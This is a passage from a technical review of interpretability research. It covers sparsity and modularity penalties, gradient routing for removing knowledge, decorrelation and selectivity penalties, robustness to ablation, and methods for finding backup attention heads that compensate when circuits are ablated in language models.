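| L1 penalty only | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| Brain-inspired | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |

The output error is the difference between the circuit's logits and the full network's. Brain-inspired training had the best average on every measure, but most of the improvement in output error came from the L1 penalty. On straight lines, the two methods' errors were well within each other's confidence intervals. The search was less than 2% faster than on the dense network. The circuits for circles also had similar accuracy, 97.0% for the brain-inspired network and 96.1% for the one with only an L1 penalty.

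The advantage in sparsity was clearer, since the brain-inspired circuits kept about a third as many connections as the L1 circuits. Nainani notes that an already sparse network yields sparser circuits, so the smaller number of connections does not show that the search found a cleaner mechanism. The dense network's larger error may also be partly due to larger logits, because penalties on weights tend to shrink a network's outputs.

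Swapping neurons increased memory use during training by about half and made training much slower. Nainani also warns that squeezing a network into fewer connections could make its neurons polysemantic. The study did not test for polysemantic neurons or backup computation.

### Modules in game-playing networks

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied a similar penalty to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. The networks moved through small grids to reach a target, in some cases while avoiding obstacles. Each had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The penalty takes the logarithm of each connection's cost:

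penalty = λ · Σ log((d − d₀) · |w| + 1)

The constant d₀ adjusts how much length matters relative to weight. The logarithm makes the penalty smaller for one strong connection than for two weaker ones. If d − d₀ is 1, the penalty is log 3 ≈ 1.10 for one weight of 2 and 2 · log 2 ≈ 1.39 for two weights of 1. The L1 penalty would be the same for both.

An algorithm then detected the modules. It started from groups of neurons with stronger internal connections than chance would produce, and merged neighboring groups when that improved a score. The score combined isolation, the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it, with how well the groups matched a second grouping based on which neurons were active together.

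The modules controlled movement along different axes. Soligo and colleagues disabled a module by setting all its parameters to −50. In one network, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 95%. In a less heavily penalized network, disabling one module reduced up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left and right moves by only 42%, so the separation was incomplete.

These tests show what the modules control, but are weak evidence that nothing else could replace them. A value of −50 is far outside the normal range and may push an action's score so low that no backup could restore it. Zero or mean ablation would have been a fairer test.

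At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, the average return (here the same as the success rate) fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle games and by 0.8% in the third. Training took 17% longer. The final networks had at most about a tenth as many parameters as the unpenalized ones.

### Gradient routing

These penalties leave training to decide what each module does. Gradient routing lets developers decide. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, leave the network's ordinary computation unchanged but control which parts learn from which data. Training normally works backward from the loss, using the gradient at each unit to calculate the gradients of the units that feed it. Gradient routing multiplies each step by a factor α that can differ from one piece of data to another:

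g(v) = Σ α(v, u) · g(u) · ∂u/∂v

Here g(v) is the gradient at unit v, and the sum covers every unit u that takes input from v. Setting α = 1 on every connection gives ordinary training, while setting α = 0 on a connection stops any learning signal from passing along it.

The clearest test for leftover copies used an autoencoder that compresses images of digits into 32 numbers. Cloud and colleagues let the digits 0 to 4 update only the part of the network that produces the first 16 numbers, and 5 to 9 only the part that produces the last 16. They also added an L1 penalty on the 32 numbers. Afterward, they trained a new decoder to reconstruct all the digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time.

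This result is not trivial, because an encoder trained on only half the digits normally captures enough to reconstruct the others too. Training a new decoder is a stricter test than ablation because it can detect information that the rest of the network does not currently use.

For language models, the procedure has three steps:

1. Expand: add new neurons to certain layers.
2. Route: train from scratch, but on selected tokens in the text to be forgotten, reduce or even reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers.
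3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then briefly fine-tune on the remaining text to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They aimed to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the data. When only some of those stories were labeled, the method removed the ability better than every alternative they tested, including leaving the labeled stories out of training. It also worked in a 700-million-parameter model.

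Gradient routing can work better than leaving out the labeled text because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the designated neurons handle part of a topic, they tend to learn related material that nobody labeled. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one channel of the residual stream, and that channel also learned to promote "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

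The fine-tuning after ablation suggests that the separation was imperfect. A commenter on a forum post about *Gradient Routing* pointed out that, before fine-tuning, deleting the added neurons greatly increased the loss on both kinds of stories. The original neurons apparently depended on the added ones for ordinary text as well. This dependence is the opposite of redundancy, but it also makes an ablation hard to interpret, because the damage extends far beyond the capability being studied.

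### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method to reduce this dependence. They reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the target topic and treat three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Reserved parts during the run | What the text updates |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target topic | On | Reserved parts only |
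| Labeled as other topics | Set to zero | Everything else |
| Unlabeled | On | Everything |

The second row trains the network to handle ordinary text with the reserved parts missing. This is like dropout that always removes the same units, and it could create backups for the same reason dropout does. If a reserved neuron learns something about grammar from unlabeled text, training on the labeled ordinary text pushes the rest of the network to learn it too. Ablating the reserved parts then does little harm to performance on ordinary text, as intended, but this would not show that those parts contributed nothing to that performance.

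There is no such reward for the target topic. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, with biology as the target. After deleting the reserved parts, they retrained the model on biology text to measure how quickly the knowledge came back, which should have been quick if hidden copies had survived.

The model needed 92 million tokens to reach the loss of a model that had never had biology removed. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 92 million, and one trained without only the biology articles needed 85 million. A model whose knowledge was suppressed after training by a standard method needed just 13 million. This is strong evidence that little usable biology remained outside the reserved parts, though the test covered a broad topic and not a specific mechanism such as name copying.

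The method needed 6% more compute to reach the same loss on other topics. In a separate experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, a model trained with the method predicted English slightly less well than one trained without the labeled Spanish text. Less information from unlabeled Spanish text leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues take this as a sign that separation may improve with scale, but these are small models.

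Later work on gradient routing has used much larger models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) trains a removable adapter, a small set of added weights, to absorb unwanted behavior during fine-tuning. Its experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model for reinforcement learning and a 32-billion-parameter model for supervised fine-tuning, compared with at most 5 billion parameters in earlier work. The original reinforcement learning test used a 273,000-parameter network on a 5 × 5 grid.

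Starting from a finished model adds another difficulty because the knowledge is already spread through it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts in a mixture-of-experts model, where each token uses only a few of many subnetworks. Masking gradients stops new hazardous text from updating the original experts but doesn't erase the hazardous knowledge already in them. The full method also masks the removable experts on general text and trains the model to send hazardous and general text to different experts. When the researchers left out one of these additions and then deleted the removable experts, the model still answered 66% or 70% of the questions on a test of hazardous biology knowledge, depending on which one they left out.

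## Penalising distributed representations, and the effect on robustness

A training penalty can also change how a network divides information among its units. Some penalties change how selectively each unit responds to one kind of input, while others penalize duplication between units. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where forcing units to specialize lowered accuracy but discouraging duplication often raised it. Neither kind of penalty guarantees that each concept has its own unit.

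### The class selectivity penalty

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, trained convolutional networks with a penalty or a reward for units that favor one class of image. A unit here is one filter, with its output averaged over the whole image. Its class selectivity index is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. Training then minimizes

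loss = prediction loss − α · (average SI)

The average covers every layer except the output layer, which has to be selective to classify inputs. A positive α raises selectivity and a negative α lowers it.

| Network and images | Normal selectivity | Accuracy with lower selectivity | Accuracy with higher selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | Up from 51.6% to 53.6% at a selectivity of 0.22, and back to normal at 0.12 | Down even at α = 0.1, and about 25% at α = 5 |
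| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | Unchanged after a 2.5-fold cut, and about 2% lower after a 20-fold cut | About 5% lower at α = 0.7 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.5% lower after a fivefold cut, and about 1% lower after a tenfold cut | Down even at α = 0.1 |

ResNet18 could therefore lose two-thirds of its selectivity without losing accuracy. A unit with a selectivity index of 0.35 responds about twice as strongly to the class that activates it most as to the others, and one with an index of 0.12 responds about 1.3 times as strongly.

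Leavitt and Morcos tested whether increasing selectivity reduced accuracy only by leaving units unused. In ResNet20, it left many units that never activated. A different activation function made all of these units active, but increasing selectivity still reduced accuracy sharply.

They also checked whether selectivity in the low-selectivity networks had just moved from single units to combinations of units. For each layer, they searched for the rotation of the activations that gave the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty got stronger, so the penalty reduced selectivity in general. But the maximum hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, where the class information may only have become more spread out across units.

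### What this says about one unit per concept

These results are evidence against forcing units to detect single classes, which is different from making them detect single concepts. A unit that detects only fur responds to cats, dogs and bears, so it has a low class selectivity index. Rewarding selectivity would push the network to replace it with a detector that is useful for fewer classes. Losing such shared detectors cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy also fell when Leavitt and Morcos raised selectivity in only the last three layers, where class detectors should be most useful.

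The index also doesn't measure whether units duplicate each other. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so if all 64 units in a layer were perfectly selective, at least seven would respond to the same class. Each unit would be easy to label, but ablating one might still change very little.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that small networks can have more neurons that each represent a single feature, with no loss of performance, when few features are present at once. Several solutions perform about equally well, and a change in training determines which one the network reaches. Adding neurons also helped give features their own neurons, but took more compute.

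Even in these networks, some features had two dedicated neurons. Together, the pair distinguished a real signal from interference from other features, then recovered the signal's strength. Ablating one of them would remove only part of a mechanism, even though both neurons respond to a single feature.

### Penalizing correlated units

A decorrelation penalty targets repetition more directly. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, introduced one called DeCov. For each pair of units i and j in a layer, it calculates the covariance of their activations h over a batch of N examples:

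C_ij = (1/N) Σ (h_i − μ_i)(h_j − μ_j)

DeCov = ½ Σ C_ij², over all pairs with i ≠ j

Here μ is a unit's average activation over the batch. Two identical units with a variance of 1 have a covariance of 1, so the penalty is ½ · (1 + 1) = 1. If one unit replaces both, the penalty is 0. DeCov therefore penalizes parallel copies in the same layer, whereas weight decay does not.

The network can partly avoid the penalty by shrinking its activations. Halving both copies' activations and doubling the next layer's weights on them leaves the network's output unchanged, but reduces the covariance to ¼ of its original value and the penalty to 1/16. Weight decay would discourage this by penalising the larger weights.

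DeCov also has no effect on a backup that is silent in the intact network, because a unit that never varies has zero covariance with every other unit. It compares units only within a layer, so it does not penalise copies in different layers.

Cogswell and colleagues wanted to reduce overfitting, not to make networks easier to interpret. They usually applied DeCov to layers near the output, with these results on images outside the training set:

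| Images | Neither method | Dropout only | DeCov only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.24% | 77.45% | 79.72% | 79.75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 38.52% | 43.55% | 40.34% | 45.10% |
| ImageNet (Network in Network) | 58.67% | 58.95% | 58.85% | 59.08% |

So discouraging one form of redundancy improved accuracy on all three datasets. In AlexNet, another ImageNet network, dropout alone usually did best. It beat DeCov alone by a couple of percentage points on larger images.

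Dropout also reduced the covariance between units, which is surprising if dropout encourages copies. Marshall and Kirchner's autoencoder showed the opposite, with activations varying along fewer directions at higher dropout rates. One possible explanation is that the activations shrank, which lowers covariance even if the units are just as alike.

Adding DeCov late did not work as well. When Cogswell and colleagues used it to fine-tune networks already trained with dropout, performance stayed the same or fell slightly. They suggest that DeCov may work against the activations that dropout produces.

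### Why decorrelation does not give each concept its own unit

Units can be completely uncorrelated while every concept is spread across all of them. Suppose concepts a and b are uncorrelated and vary equally, and two units compute

u₁ = (a + b)/√2 and u₂ = (a − b)/√2

The covariance of the units is half the difference between the variances of a and b, which is 0. DeCov therefore doesn't penalise this arrangement, even though both units are polysemantic. Ablating u₁ removes half of the signal for each concept and mixes what is left with the other concept.

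The same is true in larger layers. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) uses whitening, which makes a layer's units uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. Any rotation of a whitened layer is still whitened, so one concept could be spread evenly over 100 units, each with 1% of the concept's variance. The method therefore needs a second step to line up concepts with units. This step uses labeled examples of each concept to find a rotation that makes those examples strongly activate the unit chosen for that concept.

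Decorrelation can even favor mixed units. If pictures with wheels usually also show headlights, a wheel unit and a headlight unit will be correlated, and DeCov will penalize them. If the two concepts have equal variance, a unit for their sum and a unit for their difference are uncorrelated, so DeCov does not penalize them.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, applied a similar penalty to Llama models during preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two responses. (A different Yan factorized GPT-2's weight matrices.) The penalty improved the preference results, and Yan, Xiang and colleagues argue that decorrelation is a good stand-in for having one concept per neuron.

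Their measure cannot establish this because it uses the cosine of the angle between the activations that different inputs produce, and rotating a layer leaves those angles unchanged. A layer with one concept per neuron could therefore score the same as a layer with every concept spread over every neuron. Yan and colleagues also found that activations varied more across a layer's dimensions, which they took as a sign of sparsity, but larger activations would also increase this variation.

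### Networks that generalize well tolerate ablation better

The main objection to suppressing redundancy is that redundancy may be a property of good networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained image classifiers on data in which some or all of the labels were random. A network can fit random labels only by memorizing them. As the researchers set more randomly chosen units to zero, networks that had memorized labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Adding random noise to every unit gave the same result.

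The pattern also held without random labels. Among 200 networks with the same architecture and training images, the five that generalized best tolerated ablation better than the five that generalized worst. In another set of 192 networks with various training settings, tolerance of ablation had a rank correlation of 0.91 with test accuracy. When one network began to overfit during training, its tolerance of ablation began to fall at the same time.

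Morcos and colleagues explain that a memorizing network uses more of its capacity, so a random ablation is more likely to hit something it needs. This explanation works for a single ablation. If one network needs 20 of its 100 units and another needs 90, the chance of hitting a needed unit is 20% in the first and 90% in the second. But if all 20 units in the first network were essential, ablating 30 of its units at random would almost certainly remove at least one of them. A network that stays accurate after many ablations therefore probably has redundant copies or distributed representations, not just unused units.

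Morcos and colleagues tested dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and found that dropout increased tolerance to ablation only up to the rate used in training. Networks lost little training accuracy until the share of ablated units exceeded that rate. Beyond it, networks trained on random labels deteriorated much faster than those trained on true labels. The researchers attribute this to dropout rewarding a network for making only as many copies as it needs to withstand the training rate. Among networks trained on true labels, the dropout rate made little difference to tolerance.

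Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activations using their average and spread over a batch of examples, had a clearer effect. Convolutional networks trained with it tolerated ablation much better than those without it, and their units were less class-selective. Training without dropout may therefore leave another source of redundancy in place, at least in image models. Transformers generally use LayerNorm or RMSNorm instead, so this result may not apply to them.

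### Replies to the objection

These experiments show that generalization and tolerance of ablation often occur together, but they don't show that removing redundancy makes a network generalize worse. Memorizing random labels changes what a network has to store, as well as how many copies it keeps. DeCov is a more direct test because it penalizes overlap between units, and it improved accuracy on new images. But Cogswell and colleagues did not measure whether their networks became less tolerant of ablation, which would show whether generalization and tolerance of ablation can be separated.

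Raising class selectivity reduced accuracy. This is evidence about specialization rather than redundancy as a whole, because a selective unit can still have copies, so it supports the objection less than it appears to. The concern about memorization is also weaker for language models that see each text only once.

Morcos and colleagues also argued that highly selective units are no more important than others. In their CIFAR-10 networks, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from ablating it was −0.43. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, also found no positive relationship when they ranked neurons across a whole network, but they found that this came from combining layers. Later layers have more selective neurons and more redundancy. Ranking all the neurons together therefore compares selective neurons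 that have copies with less selective neurons in early layers that the rest of the network depends on.

Within a single layer, the relationship usually reversed, and ablating the neurons with the most information about the class did more damage than ablating random ones. This held for networks with ReLU activations but was less clear with batch normalization or another activation function.

Amjad and colleagues ablated neurons in groups and found that some layers were highly redundant. In the fourth hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative neurons to destroy the network's ability to classify images, although 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy.

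Overall accuracy can also hide damage to particular classes. Amjad and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on AlexNet that ablated the ten most informative units for one class in one layer. The network's ability to detect that class fell by more than 40% on average, even though ablating individual units had little effect on overall accuracy.

### Damage inside the network

Robustness can mean tolerating damage to the network's own parts, or tolerating altered inputs. Redundancy helps with the first kind. For example, OpenAI's quote-closing circuit has nine edges. If random damage deleted 10% of the model's edges, all nine would survive with a probability of 0.9⁹, or 39%. With two separate copies, the chance that at least one stayed intact would be 62%.

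Some networks trained for simplicity seem fragile, such as Liu, Gan and Tegmark's crescent network, which needed all its weights. Gao and colleagues did not report how their weight-sparse language models respond to random noise, further pruning or quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits.

Software does not normally lose neurons at random, so being less robust to such losses may matter little in practice. Developers do prune and quantize models to make them cheaper to run, but they can choose which weights to remove and test the result. A model with few spare connections might be harder to compress further, but only because training had already removed them. Quantization, however, slightly changes many weights at once. The rounding errors partly cancel when a signal comes from many weights, but not when it depends on one.

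### Altered inputs

In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) trained networks with their selectivity penalty and tested them on altered images. They compared ordinary corruptions, such as blur and noise, with adversarial attacks, which make small changes designed to cause an error.

Lowering selectivity improved accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions. ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet images rose from 13.5% to 17%, and it improved on all 15 types of corruption. The larger ResNet50 improved on 14 of the 15, and ResNet20 improved on 14 of 19 types in CIFAR-10 images. The effect remained after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy on clean images. Raising selectivity either made no difference or reduced accuracy.

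Under adversarial attacks the effect was reversed, and networks with higher selectivity were more resistant. (One sentence in the paper gives this result the wrong way round, but the abstract and discussion are clear.) Low-selectivity networks were still more accurate under very small attacks, because their normal accuracy was higher.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that spreading information over many units reduces the effect of ordinary corruption but gives an attacker more ways to change the output. In low-selectivity networks, small changes to the input had larger effects on the output, and the resulting changes in activations were spread over more dimensions. Selectivity made little difference to accuracy on pictures that are naturally hard to classify.

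Training for robustness also changed selectivity. Training on adversarial images raised it, while a method that trains on mixtures of altered images lowered it. All these experiments used image classifiers, and the researchers caution that the results may not apply to other tasks.

Superposition is less consistently linked to adversarial attacks. Features that share neurons interfere with one another, and an attacker might exploit this interference. But Bereska and colleagues tested several kinds of image classifier and found that adversarial training did not always reduce superposition. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should have reduced it every time.

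When a task had only two classes, adversarial training increased the number of effective features to up to twice the normal number. With ten classes, the number fell by up to 60%. But single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, and those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their features, while later layers gained up to four times as many.

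Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity gain features that defend against attacks, while networks without it keep fewer features. They leave open whether superposition makes a network more or less robust. A training method that reduces superposition could therefore make a model easier to interpret without making it more robust to attack.

None of these studies of altered inputs ablated units, so they do not show whether a network that tolerates ablation also tolerates corrupted images. Separate experiments found low selectivity in networks that tolerated ablation and in networks that tolerated corrupted images, but a shared cause is only one possible explanation.

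### Penalizing self-repair itself

None of the training methods above penalizes self-repair directly. Morcos and colleagues proposed a more direct penalty on relying too much on single units, but this would encourage redundancy. A penalty on self-repair would instead compare the direct and total effects of a randomly chosen part at each training step:

penalty = max(0, direct effect − total effect)²

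In the earlier example, head A has a direct effect of 2 logits but a total effect of 0.6, because head B supplies the other 1.4 when A is missing. The penalty is 1.4² = 1.96, and it would fall to 0 if B stopped responding to A's absence. Like dropout, this method would run the network with parts missing, but it would penalise compensation instead of rewarding it.

The penalty would not remove parallel copies that add directly to the logits, because ablating one copy lowers the total by exactly its direct effect. It could also miss self-repair in early layers. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2, later parts of the network use its output to add another 1.4, and a backup restores 1.4 when the head is ablated. The total effect of the ablation is then 2, the same as the direct effect, so the penalty does not detect the backup.

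The penalty would also discourage useful suppression, such as that of GPT-2's copy-suppression head, because the gap between direct and total effects does not distinguish suppression from a pure backup. LayerNorm's rescaling would add to the gap unless the calculation held the scaling factor fixed.

A network might also satisfy the penalty without losing its backups. If it could detect an ablation, for instance because the substitute value never occurs normally, it could learn to lower the right answer's logit whenever one happened. The total effect would then match the direct effect during training, but the backup might still respond to other kinds of ablation. Researchers could make this harder by taking varied substitutes from other inputs, and could check for it by testing the finished model with a kind of ablation not used in training. Each ablation would need at least one more run of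 the network, so the method would add substantially to the compute needed for training.

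## Finding backups in ordinary models instead

Researchers can also leave training unchanged and improve the test by ablating a component and its backups together. This works on existing models and doesn't reduce their capabilities, but it is hard to know which parts to ablate together.

### Why the right combination matters

Gong and colleagues measured how much the correct name's lead falls in GPT-2 small when they ablate the name movers, the backup heads or both. Without ablation, the lead is 2.57 logits.

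| Heads ablated | Sum of their separate effects | Effect of ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating either group as a whole does slightly less damage than expected from its members' separate effects. Only ablating both groups together exposes the redundancy, so a researcher who knew about the name movers but not the backups could easily miss it.

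Ablating every combination of heads is impractical. GPT-2 small's heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 9 quadrillion sets of 11. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, which form about 178 million triples. Gong and colleagues needed three minutes on one GPU to ablate all 1,024 heads, one at a time, on 48 prompts. At that speed, testing every triple would take about a year.

### Conditional co-ablation

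Gong and colleagues avoid this search by starting from a set of parts that researchers already know, called the primary set. Their method, conditional co-ablation, ablates every other head twice, once in the intact model and once with the primary set removed. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

score = size of the head's effect with the primary set removed − size of its effect in the intact model

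In symbols, for a head u and a primary set S:

score(u) = E(z_S − z_Su) − E(z₀ − z_u)

Here z₀ stands for the intact model's logits, and the subscripts show what has been ablated. E turns a list of logit changes v into one number:

E(v) = average over prompts of Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where pᵢ is the probability that the intact model gives token i, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Changes to likely tokens therefore count more, and an equal shift in every logit, which would not affect the prediction, counts for nothing.

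Suppose the intact model gives the right answer a probability of ½, and head B adds 1.4 to its logit only when head A is missing. Ablating B in the intact model changes nothing. Ablating it after A lowers the logit by 1.4, so B's score is ½ · ½ · 1.4² = 0.49. An irrelevant head scores 0, and so does a head that always adds 2 to the logit, because its effect is the same with or without A. The method would therefore miss parallel copies that add directly to the logits, although single ablations already measure those correctly. It would detect copies in an OR gate, where ablating one changes the output only if the other is already ablated.

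Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect contains all of its interactions with the primary set, including those that involve several primary heads at once, so they don't have to test these interactions separately. For GPT-2 small, scoring the 141 remaining heads took 283 passes through the prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the whole procedure took six minutes.

They tested the method by using the three name movers as the primary set and checking whether the eight known backups ranked highly. They scored the ranking by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which would be 0.5 for a random ranking.

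| Ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of ablation with the name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Removing the name movers helps, but subtracting each head's original effect helps more, because it excludes heads that were important all along.

The result depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 sets that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. When these sets were used in place of the name movers as the primary set, the AUC was only 0.40. The backups were evidently responding to the loss of the name movers rather than to damage in general.

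Despite the AUC of 0.94, only four of the eight known backups were among the eight highest-scoring heads, and six were among the top 20. Some of the other high-scoring heads may also be backups. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at their normal outputs, so that those eight could not compensate. Holding them lowered the right name's lead by a further 0.90 logits, compared with 0.57 for holding the known backups and 0.27 for holding random heads.

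A simpler method did almost as well in the ranking test. Heads whose output size rose and fell with that of the name movers were usually backups, and ranking heads this way gave an AUC of 0.93 without any ablation. But ablating the heads chosen this way less closely reproduced the effect of ablating the known backups.

The evidence is weaker outside this one circuit. Gong and colleagues tested four kinds of primary heads in GPT-2 small, and the average correlation between a head's score and the repair it did was only 0.12. They also tried the method on induction heads in eight other models. In every model, removing the ten highest-scoring heads along with the main induction heads did more damage than removing random ones. But a gradient method that used only the intact model did about as well on average, and ranking heads by their single-ablation effects did better in three of the eight.

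### Joint ablation in models that sort numbers

Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a larger gap between single and joint ablations. Ye trained ten small transformers, each with four layers and 20 components (attention heads and MLPs), to sort lists of three to seven numbers and tested them on longer lists. Ye then selected the components that ranked much higher by gradient size than by the damage from ablating them.

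Ablating one of these components lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of them together lowered it by 43.8. The drop from joint ablation ranged from 10 to 73 points across the ten models. In one model, single ablations slightly improved accuracy on average, but joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero.

Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but this figure compares the loss from ablating several components together with the average loss from ablating one. Ye's counts imply at least 3.5 such components per model, and their separate losses would total about 11 points. The joint loss is therefore at most about four times the sum of the separate losses.

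Ye concludes that the components compensate for one another, but the result could occur without compensation. Suppose the right number leads by 3 logits and four heads each add 1 logit to that lead. Removing one head leaves the answer right and removing all four makes it wrong, even if no head reacts to the loss of another. Accuracy alone does not distinguish this case from a dormant backup, and Ye did not measure direct effects or compare the results with random sets of the same size. The selection also favored components with small individual effects. Still, the experiment shows that pruning such components one by one, based on single ablations, could destroy the model's ability to sort.

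### Searching for a second circuit

Another approach is to delete a known circuit and repeat the search that found it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* did this in GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The task compared prompts that call for a person, such as "The bridge was inspected by the", with prompts that call for a thing, such as "The bridge was flooded by the". Circuits with about 2 to 13% of a model's connections recovered at least 85% of the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

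After the researchers deleted these circuits, the best circuit in what remained recovered less than 0.05% of the difference. When they deleted only the 20 most important connections, the best replacement recovered 2 to 6%. This is good evidence against a compact second circuit that could do the job alone. The search could still have missed a backup that is spread widely through the model. The researchers note that it could also have missed one that appears only with different data or a different measure of success.

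The design may also have suppressed some backups. Connections from the input to the first MLP layer were among the most important, so a backup that relied on the same early signal would have failed too. The deleted connections carried values from the opposite prompt, so a backup would have had to outweigh a signal for the wrong answer, which is harder than replacing a missing signal.

The models do seem to have other ways of tracking animacy. When the researchers changed both the prompts and the expected answers, the original circuits were right in only 5 to 52% of cases, depending on the model, while the full models were right in 84 to 94%. A search that used only the original prompts would not necessarily find whatever the models used on the new ones.

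### Small circuits in dense models

Ablating parts together is easier if a behavior depends on few parts. Arora and colleagues found a 200-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that some behaviors in dense models depend on few parts. The circuit was about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, so it needed no second network to make the model's units readable.

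To find the circuit, the researchers multiplied each neuron's change in activation between two prompts by the gradient of the output. They computed the gradient in a single backward pass, holding the attention weights, normalization factors and part of each neuron's activation function fixed. A perfectly dormant backup has no gradient in the intact model, so this search could not select one directly. But when they ablated the whole circuit and left the other neurons running, those neurons contributed almost nothing to the right answer. For this task, no strong backup seems to exist among the remaining MLP neurons. The test could not detect backup attention heads, because the baseline was a model with all its MLP neurons ablated but its attention intact.

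The same approach worked on questions with two steps, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The search selected 257 neurons, and the researchers sorted 23 with clear descriptions into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of one neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. Changing the group for the general idea of a state did not alter the top answer. That group may have been irrelevant, or other neurons may have compensated for the change.

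These circuits have few neurons but many connections. Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections between neurons to recover over 80% of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement. They also say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Yan and colleagues used sparse weight decomposition to split GPT-2's matrices into sparse factors. When they replaced a single matrix this way, the result matched the accuracy of trained replacements with less than 1% of the data those needed, and the resulting circuits had fewer connections. Splitting the matrix exactly into dense factors did not have this advantage, so the benefit came from the sparsity. Because one version of the method needs only the model's weights, researchers could apply it repeatedly during training to see how circuits develop.

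However, it can split the same matrix into different units depending on the starting point, data or sparsity level, so two units that look like copies in one decomposition may not exist in another. Some units also interact through the MLP's activation function, so ablating one changes the effect of others. Researchers would still need to ablate units jointly to find backups among them.

### Whether the circuits describe a task

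A small circuit is less useful if it changes with every input, or if every other task depends on it too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both possibilities in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest importance scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of the examples. They measured consistency by the share of an average example's units that belonged to the task's circuit, and specificity by

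specificity gap = accuracy lost on a task from ablating its own circuit − average accuracy lost on it from ablating another task's circuit

| Units | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent, but performance on a task fell nearly as much when another task's circuit was ablated as when its own was. In one Llama model, the six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. A large effect from ablating a shared component shows that the model needs it, but reveals little about how the model performs a particular task.

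Neuron circuits were specific but hardly consistent across examples. Redundancy could explain this if many neurons can do the same job and different ones rank highest on different examples. Alternatively, adding 12 and 30 may require different neurons from adding 45 and 7. Li and Subramani's experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

Their result does not directly contradict that of Arora and colleagues. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is at least 22,000, while the subject-verb circuit has about 200. A small set of important neurons could recur across examples while the thousands of less important ones changed. The subject-verb sentences also followed a few fixed templates, which would make their circuits more consistent.

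The choice of importance score is a more serious problem. Li and Subramani compared two methods and found that the head-and-layer circuits the methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, where 1 means identical. With one of the methods, circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average. A researcher looking for a circuit's backups could therefore get quite different answers depending on how they found the circuit.

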